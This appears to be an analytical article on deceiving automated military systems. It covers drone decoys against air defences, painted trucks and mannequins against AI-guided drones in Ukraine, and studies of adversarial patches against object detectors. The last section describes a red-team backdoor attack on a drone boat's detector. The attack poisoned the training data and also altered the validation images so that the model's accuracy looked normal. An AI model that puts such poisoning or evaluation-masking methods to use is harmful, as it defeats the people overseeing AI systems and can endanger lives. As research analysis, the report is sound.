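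Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones that fly into their targets. One of them, the Sting, costs about $2,500, according to the War on the Rocks essay. At that price, destroying a $10,000 decoy costs the defender less than the attacker, and destroying a $2,500 Gerbera costs both sides about the same if the first Sting hits. In *Dispatch Sep 3–7 2026* (2026), the Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of open-source investigators, credits interceptor drones with much of Ukraine's success against ordinary Shaheds. The team links a fall in the overall interception rate, from 92% in May 2026 to 83% in August, to the smaller share of ordinary Shaheds in Russian attacks.

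Ukraine also sends decoys into Russia. The essay names the long-range Spectr, which OM Defence System built to exhaust Russian air defences. Dagens' *Russia faces a new challenge as Ukraine reveals clever strategy* reports that a Ukrainian commander told CNN his forces had launched hundreds of decoys, some empty and some armed. He also described jet-powered decoys that imitate cruise or ballistic missiles. Nobody has independently confirmed how well the decoys work.

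### Why a defence fires at probable decoys

A drone flying at 600 kilometres an hour covers the last two kilometres to its target in 12 seconds. When dozens arrive together, a crew has little time to examine each one, which is a strong argument for automating the decision to fire. Automation removes the delay, but someone must still decide how certain the system must be before it fires.

Suppose there is a probability p that an incoming drone is armed. Shooting it down costs C, and an armed drone that gets through does damage worth L. If the shot always succeeds and decoys are harmless, firing is the cheaper choice whenever

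p × L > C, or p > C / L.

If an interceptor costs $500,000 and a hit on a power station would do $20 million in damage (both figures are invented), the defender should fire whenever the chance that a drone is armed exceeds 0.5 / 20 = 2.5%. That includes a drone that is 97% likely to be a decoy. Better recognition software therefore saves fewer shots than one might expect, because holding fire makes sense only when a drone is almost certain to be a decoy.

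C is higher than the interceptor's price when stocks are low. A missile fired at a drone at midnight can't be used against a cruise missile at 2 a.m., so C rises as the battery runs low on missiles. An experienced crew can become more selective during the night, but an automated system does so only if its designers have programmed it to account for the remaining stock and possible later attacks.

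A second invented example shows the effect on a whole attack. Russia sends 50 armed drones and 50 decoys. The defence engages 95% of the armed drones and 60% of the decoys, using one interceptor to destroy each target. On average it fires 77.5 interceptors, 47.5 of them (about 61%) at armed drones and 30 at decoys. The 30 interceptors fired at decoys cost $15 million at $500,000 each, while the 50 decoys cost the attacker $0.5 million at $10,000 each.

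The defenders could raise the threshold for firing. Suppose the stricter setting engages 80% of the armed drones and 20% of the decoys:

| | Fires readily | Fires selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drones engaged | 47.5 | 40 |
| Decoys engaged | 30 | 10 |
| Interceptors used | 77.5 | 50 |
| Share of shots aimed at armed drones | 61% | 80% |
| Armed drones that get through, unlimited interceptors | 2.5 | 10 |
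| Armed drones that get through, 60 interceptors | about 13 | 10 |

With unlimited interceptors, the selective setting saves 27.5 shots, worth $13.75 million, but lets through 7.5 more armed drones. It saves money overall only if those extra drones do less than about $1.8 million of damage each, on average. Most defenders of a city or a power station would choose to fire readily.

With only 60 interceptors, firing readily becomes the worse choice. If armed drones and decoys arrive in random order, the battery runs out of interceptors after about 77 have arrived, and every later drone gets through. The attacker can do more damage by sending all 50 decoys first. The battery fires 30 interceptors at them, which leaves 30 for the 50 armed drones, and 20 get through. The Russian newspaper Izvestia described this order of attack in October 2024, according to the Associated Press, though a Ukrainian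 marksman told the agency that a decoy he shot down had been among the last in its group.

If the defender uses Sting interceptors at $2,500 each, the 30 wasted shots cost $75,000, well below the price of the decoys. A defender with enough Stings, and enough crews to fly them, can afford to fire readily all night.

### Exhausting a defence and misleading it

A defence can run out of interceptors without misjudging a single drone. According to the War on the Rocks essay, saturation consumes resources without producing a specific false decision. To produce such a decision, an attacker has to make the defence accept something specific and false, such as that a raid is coming from the north when the bombers are in the south.

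A group of MALDs can draw interceptors. It can also appear on radar as a formation of full-sized fighters, while the stealth aircraft behind it return much smaller echoes. The defenders may then direct their attention or their aircraft to the wrong place before they have fired a shot.

A decoy can also be useful even if it fools the defenders only briefly. Russian decoys help locate Ukrainian air defences and map radar coverage at different heights, according to the commander in the Gwara Media report, and some carry a live camera. A battery that switches on its radar to examine a suspicious drone may give away its position even if it correctly holds fire.

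Cheap interceptors help keep defenders from running out of ammunition, but they do little to correct a false picture of where the attack is. Better classification helps correct that picture, but it saves ammunition only when the software can identify a drone as a decoy with enough confidence to leave it alone. If that identification is wrong, an armed drone gets through without anyone firing at it, which is worse than wasting a shot on a decoy.

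### How well defenders tell decoys apart

In November 2024, Ihnat told the Associated Press that a drone was "just a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude, and that his forces could not identify it in flight. The marksman said he learned what he had hit only after it came down. Ukraine has since built up a large network of sensors. The CSIS paper describes tens of thousands of microphones that track drones by sound, and a shared system, DELTA, that combines their reports with radar data. It doesn't report how often the microphones and DELTA distinguish a decoy from a Shahed.

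No published figure gives that rate. The official counts of strike drones show that Ukraine can estimate the mix of armed drones and decoys in an attack, but the counts are often round numbers, and analysts may work them out afterwards from wreckage and flight paths. The counts don't show that anyone knew which drones were armed in time to hold fire on the decoys.

Interception figures suggest indirectly that Ukraine's defenders were probably not leaving many decoys alone. In the week of 22–28 November 2026, Ukraine shot down or suppressed 91% of all ordinary Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiyas counted together, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The October counts imply that a little under half of the propeller drones were decoys. If the same was true that week, Ukraine stopped about four-fifths of the decoys even if every drone that got through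 was a decoy. The defenders may have been unable to identify decoys in time, or stopping them may have become cheap. The figure also includes drones brought down by jamming, which can affect decoys without anyone targeting them specifically.

Software may do better once engineers have enough recordings of confirmed decoys to train it. The War on the Rocks essay, though written by someone who makes decoys, predicts that a new decoy will work for only a short time before the other side retrains its software. The author presents this as a hypothesis because armed forces don't publish their classifiers' decisions.

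Russia has made the distinction less useful by arming its decoys. In October 2025 Ihnat warned that Gerberas could carry explosives. A year later, Zoria (2026), in *Built as a cheap Shahed lookalike, Russia's Gerbera now flies*, described photographs of an enlarged Gerbera-2 with a 10-kilogram warhead and a separate bag of incendiary mixture. Ukrainian military intelligence has since published details of a version with a 25-kilogram warhead, a range of 1,200 kilometres and a rear-facing camera to spot interceptor drones. Software that learned from earlier wreckage to treat anything resembling a Gerbera as harmless could now let a warhead through.

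## Painted trucks and mannequins against camera-guided drones in Ukraine

The drones that look for Russian supply trucks in Ukraine use cameras, so radar reflectors don't work against them. In 2026 Russian troops tried to deceive the cameras, first with paint and later with mannequins. Such disguises make the most sense against drones whose software searches for targets by itself, and published accounts differ on how many drones do that.

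### How much the drones decide for themselves

Russian bloggers usually name the American-made Hornet as the drone these disguises are meant to fool. It is a small fixed-wing aircraft that dives into its target with a warhead of up to 4.5 kilograms. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) says that Perennial Autonomy, a company owned by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes the drone, and that it reached Ukraine in spring 2025. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the United States, says that Ukraine has used it only since spring 2026 and that it costs $6,000. The earlier date is more likely, because an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov said in June 2026 that his unit had been receiving Hornets for almost a year (Altman, 2026, *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*).

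Shumlianskyi says the Hornet usually follows a road at a height of up to 200 metres. Its software labels the objects it recognises on the operator's screen, and the operator picks one. The drone locks on from 300 to 500 metres away and dives by itself, so jamming the radio link at that point has little effect. The Hornet is a semi-autonomous weapon when used this way.

The Azov officer said the software can also recognise a type of target and attack it without an operator, but that his unit's policy leaves the decision exclusively to the operator. In the same answer, he said a person "usually" makes the final decision. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation initiative, told RFE/RL that strikes are "always authorized by a human". In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence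 intelligence company Janes, described Ukraine launching hundreds of Hornets towards an approximate area and letting AI direct them onto targets as they find them. All three accounts can be true if the software finds the targets and a person approves each one. But the approval is a rule about how to use the drone, and a video of a strike doesn't show whether the crew followed it.

At least one Ukrainian drone seems to fall outside the rule. Weapons technology specialist Amy McAuliffe reports in Salon that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had struck occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. Nobody can authorise individual targets for such a drone after launch. Fedorov added that Ukraine had not mass-produced it. Most Ukrainian systems are less autonomous. McAuliffe describes a module that guides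 a drone over only the last 500 metres, after an operator has chosen the target.

Russia's V2U may be the clearest case of an autonomous weapon in this war. Ukraine's Defence Intelligence says it has the "ability to autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). An operator could still fly it by hand over a mobile phone network at that time, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). In September 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, said he had examined three V2Us with no modem. Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026) also quotes him as saying the drone had attacked crowds at a market.

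Without a modem, nobody could steer or stop the drone after launch. But this doesn't prove that its software chose a target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a modem either. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* therefore also relies on the V2U's onboard computer and combat behaviour to conclude that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. Beskrestnov sounded more cautious in June 2026. According to tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*, he said that AI that picks its own target was still in early combat testing on both sides, though he was speaking mainly of Shahed-type drones.

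On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe AI chose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites The New York Times. McAuliffe writes that people had selected the petrol station and the software picked only the exact point to hit.

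A disguise that fools only software could work against a V2U for its whole flight, and against a Hornet even if a human authorises every strike. The operator can refuse a strike when the software marks a civilian van by mistake, but if the software fails to mark a painted truck, the operator has nothing to approve. Someone watching several drones at once may never look closely at that stretch of road.

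### Striped trucks in May, dummy gunners in November

First Corps Azov tested longer-range versions of its drones in early winter and began using them in combat in January or February 2026. The officer said that trucks far behind the front carry more cargo than those near it, and that Russia cannot protect every kilometre of road. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that strikes on logistics vehicles began rising in January and reached 130 in May.

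Photographs of painted trucks appeared at the end of that month. On 31 May, www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) showed a KAMAZ lorry with black and white stripes over almost its entire surface, including the wheels. A day later, Newdick's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (2026) described two patterns, the stripes and a leaf-like swirl on a Ural lorry. RFE/RL suggested on 4 June that the swirl might be the next step after the stripes. But both patterns had been reported three days earlier, so they were more likely parallel experiments than a response to new Ukrainian software.

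On 8 November the Ukrainian Telegram channel Exilenova+ published a 12-second video of fake Russian roadside positions, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*. The next day The Moscow Times' *Россия стала использовать фальшивые позиции с манекенами солдат* (2026) described photographs of pickup trucks carrying mannequins in helmets and camouflage, with imitation machine guns. The decoys copy the mobile fire groups that Russia posts along roads to shoot down drones. Some of the mannequins stand on vehicles that no longer run, as UA.News' *Occupiers are placing dummy machine-gunners on old cars to distract Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports.

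The paint is meant to hide a real truck by making it look unlike the images from which the drone's software learned, whereas a mannequin has to resemble those images to pass as a target. A mannequin can also fool a person who sees it briefly on a small screen, so its use is weak evidence that Russian troops had AI in mind. Exilenova+ only supposed that they did. Geekweek Interia's *Manekiny zamiast żołnierzy. Rosjanie znaleźli nowy sposób na ukraińskie drony* mentions a simpler benefit, that the enemy wastes ammunition.

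That benefit could be real even at a low success rate. According to the War on the Rocks essay on decoys, a ground decoy should cost less than the weapon that attacks it. High-end inflatable armoured vehicles cost $10,000 to $100,000, more than a $6,000 Hornet, but a wrecked pickup with a dressed mannequin almost certainly costs less. The Hornet may also tend to attack such a decoy. Shumlianskyi reports cases in which one switched from its first target to infantry, and infers that fire groups may be on its list of priorities.

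### Why an unfamiliar pattern can hide a truck

An object detector scores many regions of each video frame for every class of object it was trained to detect, and marks only the regions that score above a threshold. It can return nothing, unlike a simple classifier, which must assign one of its labels. The detector treats a truck that scores too low as part of the background.

Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns for itself which colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with each label. For Russian trucks, dark green paint and the "Z" symbol would be obvious clues. Stripes cover the green and add hard edges to panels that were plain on the trucks the model learned from. They also break up the dark circles of the wheels, which might otherwise help the detector identify a vehicle. Todd Humphreys of the University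 of Texas says the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning that they differ too much from the examples used to train the model.

Nobody has to know the model's weights to achieve this. Faint random noise barely moves a score, but paint makes large changes, and it changes whole groups of neighbouring pixels together. Suppose the linear model from the missile-boat example, with its 10,000 pixels and average weight of 0.01, now looks for trucks and gives a plain one a score of +1.5. A painter divides the image into 100 patches of 100 pixels and makes each patch 0.5 brighter or darker at random. If the weights within a patch all have the same sign and size, each patch moves the score by

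0.5 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5

up or down. The 100 random moves partly cancel, but they typically leave a total change of about √100 × 0.5 = 5, which is far more than 1.5. About 38% of such patterns push the score below zero and hide the truck. Most of the others raise it.

A real detector is far more complicated, and a truck's score probably has more room to fall than to rise once its familiar features are gone. But the example shows that someone improvising a pattern cannot tell in advance whether it will work, which may be why at least two patterns appeared at once.

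An adversarial patch involves much less guesswork because its maker computes it against a model, and even a small patch may be enough. No published evidence suggests that anyone computed the stripes or swirls. Russian forces have captured a Hornet, but without the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. They could not have used the captured drone to compute a pattern against its own model, though they could have used a substitute model.

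A person still recognises the truck because paint doesn't hide its cab, cargo bed or shadow, or the fact that it is driving along a road at the speed of a truck. People also know that a truck can be any colour, which a model learns only if its training images are varied enough. The stripes make the truck more conspicuous to people. Newdick therefore thinks the paint is useful only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see it, even through a sensor, and that it is presumably meant to avoid detection during the automated search. Once an operator has selected the truck, high-contrast stripes may even make it easier for the drone to follow.

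The stripes resemble the dazzle paint of the First World War, which the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's range, speed and heading. Ukrainian experts cited in UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* say the approach makes almost no sense against drones because machine vision works on quite different principles. They are right that the old mechanism doesn't carry over, but the stripes could still defeat a detector that wasn't trained on them, which their objection doesn't address.

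### Tyres and painted aircraft on airfields

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. From about August 2023, satellite images showed bombers at the Engels air base with old tyres laid across their wings. Tyres break up the smooth outline and even colour that a missile's image-matching seeker might use to recognise a plane from above. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Newdick treats this as confirmation of the Russian motive. Moore's remark is better evidence that the models have this weakness, since she was giving an example in a talk about AI and data and reported no missile that had missed because of tyres.

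Russian crews have also painted aircraft outlines on concrete. In April 2024 the British Ministry of Defence published an image of a painted Su-30 fighter at Kirovskoe airfield in Crimea and said similar paintings had appeared at at least 12 other bases, according to The Defense Post. Forces News' *Pretend planes and silhouettes of subs* shows a painted submarine beside a real one in port.

These outlines are meant to look like additional targets, but they are poor decoys against anyone with time to look. The defence news site TWZ points out that a flat silhouette can be distinguished from a real aircraft even in commercial satellite images, and that radar satellites would remove any doubt. Forces News' *Unhappy landings* describes real aircraft stopping on top of the paintings, which revealed that they were fake. A missile in its last seconds, with one camera and no earlier images for comparison,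 might do worse than an analyst, but no public record shows that this has happened.

### Evidence that the disguises work

The photographs show that some trucks had the paint and that dummy positions stood beside some roads, but not how many trucks were painted or how long the practice lasted. The motive is an inference. It is a fairly safe one for the paint, because the paint appeared just as the strikes increased and is no use for hiding from people.

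The effect of the stripes is unknown. De Cubber and Humphreys think that unfamiliar patterns would impair a detector, but they inferred this from how such models work and had not tested a Hornet. The Azov officer said on 9 June that no Russian tactic was protecting the supply routes yet, but he had an interest in saying so, and the first photographs were less than two weeks old. One of the Russian bloggers who publicised the stripes doubted that they would affect modern algorithms, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article. His doubt carries some weight because he had no obvious reason to play down his own side's idea. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* found no reliable data on the mannequins' effectiveness.

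The type of camera may matter more than the pattern. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that the paint would offer very little protection if a drone relied mainly on thermal imaging. According to Shumlianskyi, the Hornet has two daytime cameras, and Russian sources first reported an experimental thermal one in early spring 2026. The basic model could therefore be vulnerable to paint. A thermal camera should also help expose the dummies, which have no body heat and often stand on vehicles with cold engines. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's claim that its AI already distinguishes decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, but gives no error rates.

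The most direct test is to run the drone's software on footage of the same trucks with and without paint, and compare how often it detects them. Ukraine could do this easily and has good reason to keep the result secret. The test would have to use whole flights rather than single frames, because each frame gives the detector another chance to spot the truck. If it has a 30% chance of spotting a painted truck in each frame, it would have an 83% chance of spotting the truck at least once in five independent frames. The real figure would be lower, because a pattern that makes the detector miss the truck in one frame will tend to make it miss in the next.

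Outsiders would have to judge the paint from losses. They would need to know how many trips painted and plain trucks made on the same roads in the same weeks, and how many hits each kind took. Suppose 5% of trips by plain trucks end in a hit and paint halves that to 2.5%. A study would need about 900 trips of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Those trips would produce about 68 hits. RSIS counted roughly twice that many strikes in May, so there are enough hits, but nobody outside the Russian army knows the number of trips. Published strike videos can't replace that number, because Ukrainian units choose which ones to release. A video of a striped truck exploding shows that the paint doesn't always work, but units have little reason to publish video of a drone flying past a striped truck without detecting it.

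Even accurate counts of strikes on painted and unpainted trucks could mislead, because commanders might paint the trucks carrying the most valuable cargo or send painted trucks along the most dangerous roads. A comparison would also have to separate strikes in which the software found the truck from those in which an operator did, since paint should matter only in the first kind.

### Retraining and the danger to civilian vehicles

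If the paint works, it probably won't work for long. Humphreys expects Ukraine to retrain its software on thousands of images of painted trucks, after which Russia can change the pattern and restart the cycle. The Brave1 spokesman said only that both sides were continuously testing and adapting.

Each side has an advantage in this cycle. A crew can repaint a truck in a day without knowing anything about the software, while the developers must first notice the new pattern and collect or simulate images of it. But one software update can improve every drone, and the Russians have to repaint trucks one at a time. Newdick suggests that developers could train drones to hunt the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Painted trucks would then be in more danger than plain ones. Russian troops could respond by painting stripes on wrecks.

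Dummies could also poison the training data. If Ukrainian developers mistake the mannequins for gunners when labeling images, the next version of the software will be more likely to make the same mistake.

The more serious problem is that a retrained detector might also mark civilian vehicles or buildings. Military and civilian vehicles share the roads that Ukraine attacks, and KAMAZ builds lorries for both markets. Marijan warns that a system trained too heavily on one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. De Cubber says, of training more generally, that a detector trained on military buses should not apply what it has learned to school buses.

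Developers could train the detector to ignore paint and rely on shape, so that they don't have to train it on each new pattern. But colour and markings are much of what distinguishes an army lorry from a civilian one of the same model. A detector that ignores them will recognise a striped army lorry, but will also mistake civilian lorries of that model for military ones.

Invented numbers show how quickly the balance can change. Suppose 100 military and 900 civilian vehicles use a road each day. The original detector marks 90% of the military vehicles and 1% of the civilian ones, or 90 and 9. Paint reduces the first figure to 40. The developers broaden the detector until it marks 85% of the military vehicles, and its error rate on civilian vehicles rises to 6%:

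| | Military vehicles marked | Civilian vehicles marked | Civilian share of all marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector, plain trucks | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| Original detector, painted trucks | 40 | 9 | 18% |
| Broadened detector, painted trucks | 85 | 54 | 39% |

The broadened detector finds nearly all the lost targets, but it also marks six times as many civilian vehicles. A developer who measured only the recovered targets would call it a success. If there were enough drones to attack everything marked, an operator who caught nine out of ten of these mistakes would still approve about five attacks on civilian vehicles a day. With no radio link to the drone, an operator couldn't catch any of them.

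## Tests of attacks on image recognition from the air and at sea

Nobody has published a comparison of how a drone's software responds to the same Russian truck with and without stripes. Researchers have run such comparisons on public detectors, using pictures of cars, aircraft and ships. They test adversarial patches, which are patterns computed to fool a detector, whereas Russian troops seem to have improvised their patterns. A patch often hides an object from the detector its designer used but tends to work less well against others. Most of the tests took place entirely on a computer.

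### How a computer designs a patch

The designer of a patch needs a detector, photographs of the target and a starting pattern, which can be random. A program pastes the pattern onto the target in each photograph, runs the detector and records the highest score the target receives. It uses the gradient to adjust the pattern so that this score falls, and repeats the process many times. Unlike the faint changes in the missile-boat example, a patch alters only a small part of the image, but it can change that part by any amount.

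A pattern tuned to one photograph may fail on the next. In every round the program therefore shrinks, rotates, brightens or darkens the patch at random, and it looks for the pattern P with the lowest average score:

minimise the average of S(x, t, P) over all photographs x and viewing conditions t,

where S is the detector's highest score for the target. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation.

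Suppose a detector marks anything that scores above 0.5, and a drone views a truck from 200, 100 and 50 metres as it approaches. With pattern A, the truck scores 0.85, 0.80 and 0.05, an average of 0.57. With pattern B, it scores 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, an average of 0.40. The program selects pattern B, which hides the truck at all three distances. Pattern A lowers the score far more at 50 metres, but the drone has already detected the truck at 200 metres.

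A patch designed to work from every angle and in every light is usually less effective in any one situation than a patch made for that situation alone. Tests on a single photograph therefore tend to overstate how well a patch works in the field.

### Why printing, weather and altitude weaken a patch

Designers of adversarial patches usually penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce. They also penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, because a camera blurs fine detail. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) measured the effect of this smoothness penalty by simulating patterned strips on the ground around a car. Without the penalty, the strips reduced the detector's confidence by 33%. A moderate penalty raised the reduction to about 80%, but a very strong one raised it only to 47%, because the pattern became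 almost a single colour.

Weather changes the colours and contrast that reach the camera. Fog can wash out a pattern, but bad weather also hinders the detector. Researchers often measure a detector by its average precision, a score that rises when it finds more of the real objects and falls when it marks things that aren't there. Simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of light reduced the average precision of Woo and Lee's detector from 56% to 34% before they added any patch.

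Their results are mixed on whether to include simulated weather in the design of a patch. Patches designed without weather reduced the detector's confidence more, but patches designed with it left the detector with a lower average precision in all six comparisons. For a patch on a car's roof in clear images, average precision was 4.1% with weather in the design and 6.0% without. They conclude that including weather doesn't help and may do harm, but average precision is closer to what matters in war, which is whether the drone finds the vehicle.

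A camera captures less detail on the ground from higher up. If a camera at 60 metres records two centimetres of ground per pixel, a sheet measuring 1.19 by 0.84 metres, about the size of Woo and Lee's roof patch, covers roughly 59 by 42 pixels. At 600 metres the same camera records 20 centimetres per pixel, and the sheet covers only about 6 by 4 pixels, too few to show much of a pattern. The designer could use larger blocks of colour, but the size of the roof limits how many fit.

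### Aircraft and cars from above

Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, objected that earlier patches for military aircraft were garish and so large that they extended beyond the aircraft. They designed patches that blend into the picture and tested them on five photographs of planes on the ground and in flight. They had full knowledge of the detector, a public model called Faster R-CNN, and their patches reduced its average precision from 99.99% to 6.71%. A conspicuous patch reduced it to 7.27%, so making the patches blend in did not weaken the attack on these images.

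The test conditions strongly favoured the patch. The researchers computed a separate pattern for each photograph and cropped the photographs so that the patch filled 20 to 30% of each image. An air force would need a pattern that works in future photographs. A plain white square also reduced average precision to 69%, so part of the effect came simply from covering the aircraft.

Woo and Lee tested attacks on a real street as well as in simulation. They had full knowledge of the detector they attacked, YOLOv3, an older public model that they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars. In simulation, the best patch on the car's roof cut average precision from 56% to about 4%, and strips around the car cut it to about 5%.

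They attribute the fall mainly to the computed patterns, but their control test weakens that claim. A random pattern on the roof cut average precision to 20%. This drop was more than two-thirds of the whole fall, which suggests that an uncomputed pattern can produce much of the effect if it covers enough of the vehicle. Their measure of confidence supports the claim better, since a computed roof patch reduced it by up to 73% and a random one by 29%.

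For the physical test, the researchers filmed three cars with printed patches from a height of about 40 metres, and from a drone at about 60 metres. They compared the detector's average scores for cars with and without a patch. In the street, the roof patch cut the score to between 20 and 34% of normal, depending on the car, the light and whether the car was moving. Strips on the ground cut it to 43% and 75% in two cases. In drone footage of a car park, the roof patch cut it to 21, 51 and 75%. The table of these results cites a 2022 paper by another team, so the measurements may be several years older than the paper that reports them.

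Measured by confidence, the strips were more effective than the roof patch in simulation, but the patch was more effective on real cars. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position beside the car, so small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disrupt them, while a roof patch stays fixed to its target. A moving truck can't use strips on the ground.

An average score is also limited evidence of whether a drone would find the car. Suppose a car normally scores 0.9 and a patch reduces the average to 0.27. If the car scores 0.27 in every frame, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 never marks it. But the car may instead score 0.9 in 30% of the frames and zero in the rest. At 25 frames a second, the detector would mark it seven or eight times every second.

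### Ships from above and drone boats from the shore

A ship is harder to cover than a car because it has far more surface. In *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) designed patches against three versions of the public detector YOLOv5 and tested them only digitally, on overhead pictures of ships. Patches made with full knowledge of each version reduced average precision from 99% to between 31 and 39%. Random patches of the same size left it at 88 to 93%, so the computed pattern caused most of the drop.

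The patches succeeded 49 to 58% of the time against the version of the model used to design them, but 31 to 50% of the time against the other two versions. These are weak tests of transfer, because the three versions are different sizes of the same model and were trained on the same pictures.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their attack succeeds less often than attacks on everyday objects. They blame the small patch, which can't cover a ship's key features. They scaled each patch to 0.12 of the ship's size. If that ratio refers to length, a 150-metre warship would need a patch 18 metres long.

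In the newest of these tests, *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) studied shore cameras at a port, used to spot attacking drone boats among ordinary traffic. Here the side that sends the weapon tries to deceive the defender's software. He trained three detectors on about 25,000 images of vessels, including 261 of drone boats. Without a patch, they found 91 to 96% of the drone boats in the test images. He then digitally added patches to the lower hull and tested the attack at three levels of attacker knowledge.

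| Test | Target | Detector | Patch | Knowledge of the model | Result | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise and Plested | Aircraft | Faster R-CNN | 20–30% of the cropped image | Full | Average precision falls from 99.99% to 6.71% | Digital |
| Woo and Lee | Cars from above | YOLOv3 | Sheet on the roof | Full | Average precision falls from 56% to 4–6% | Digital |
| Woo and Lee | Cars from 40 and 60 metres | YOLOv3 | Printed sheet, 1.19 by 0.84 metres | Full | Confidence falls to 20–75% of normal | Physical |
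| Liu and colleagues | Ships from above | Three sizes of YOLOv5 | 0.12 of the ship's size | Full | Average precision falls from 99% to 31–39% | Digital |
| Reifschneider | Drone boats from shore | Two sizes of YOLO11 | About 35% of the boat's shorter side in the image | Full | 18–23% of detected boats disappear | Digital |
| Reifschneider | Drone boats from shore | Two sizes of YOLO11 | Same | Related model only | 18–29% disappear | Digital |
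| Reifschneider | Drone boats from shore | RT-DETR | Same | Different type of model | 5–8% disappear | Digital |

The results for drone boats are much weaker than the others, partly because Reifschneider's test was harder. The patch had to work despite changes in distance and angle, blur, glare, spray and rough sea. The smallest boats measured 32 pixels on their shorter side, which left room for a patch about 11 pixels across. He also excluded boats that the viewing conditions had already hidden, so that their effect wasn't attributed to the patch. In some cases, glare and spray helped the patch, raising the share of hidden boats by up to 22 percentage points.

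The samples are small. The lowest figure for an attacker with full knowledge comes from 6 boats out of 33, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 34%. The apparent advantage of knowing only a related model is therefore probably due to chance. The drop to 5–8% against a different type of model is more believable, because it also appears in the most severe viewing conditions, where the rate never exceeded 17%.

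Reifschneider also tried to make the detectors label a drone boat as a fishing or recreational boat. None of 420 attempts succeeded, though the true success rate could still be several per cent, because the attempts reused the same few dozen images per detector. By contrast, an earlier study that he cites used the same kind of calculation to get cars labelled as buses, and succeeded in over 90% of both digital and physical trials. Perhaps a small patch on a low hull can't imitate the mast, cabin and outline of a fishing boat, whereas a car already resembles a bus in many ways.

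An attacker at sea can more easily look harmless by using a real fishing boat. Houthi forces in Yemen have done this in the Red Sea, sometimes with dummies aboard. This disguise requires no knowledge of the software and may also fool human lookouts.

### Attacks on a real drone boat at Plymouth

In *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) of the University of Plymouth attacked Bauza, an experimental drone boat that the university operates with the Royal Navy, as an enemy would. The boat isn't a weapon, but it deploys sensors that support the hunt for submarines. The framework is a checklist of steps, in order: agreeing the limits of a test, gathering information, carrying out the attacks, making repairs and retesting.

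A remote crew normally steers the boat Bauza over a satellite link. If the link fails, software takes over, using a forward camera and a version of the public detector YOLOv8 that the developers trained on pictures of marine objects. The boat can continue its mission if the detector finds nothing ahead, but it stops and waits for the link to return if the detector finds any object. An attack that only changed an object's label would therefore achieve little, but one that hid a vessel from the detector could cause a collision.

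The most effective attack was a backdoor, a form of data poisoning in which the model behaves normally until a chosen mark appears. The team wrote a program that altered the stored training images and their labels, and used a USB device to install it on a developer's computer. The model learned from the altered data not to recognise a vessel whenever a multicoloured pattern was visible. The program also altered the images used to check the model, so the usual accuracy figures would have looked normal.

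For safety, the team ran the dangerous trials on Yellow Tin, a much smaller boat with the same recognition model, and kept manual control of the throttle. The model correctly detected another vessel until that vessel displayed the printed pattern. According to the paper, Yellow Tin then ran into the vessel. Walter and colleagues tried patterns ranging from an A4 sheet to a two-by-one-metre panel. Large, bright patterns worked from further away than small ones or marine camouflage. The direction of the sunlight affected the results, and salt or water on the camera housing weakened both the attack and ordinary recognition.

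Walter and colleagues also attacked the model without changing its training data, but they did so only digitally. Faint changes spread over a picture of a boat reduced the boat's score from 0.82 to below the detection threshold of 0.3. Attacks limited to 50 pixels had little success. The researchers consider such attacks unlikely in practice, because an enemy who could alter the camera's images in real time could probably take over the boat by simpler means.

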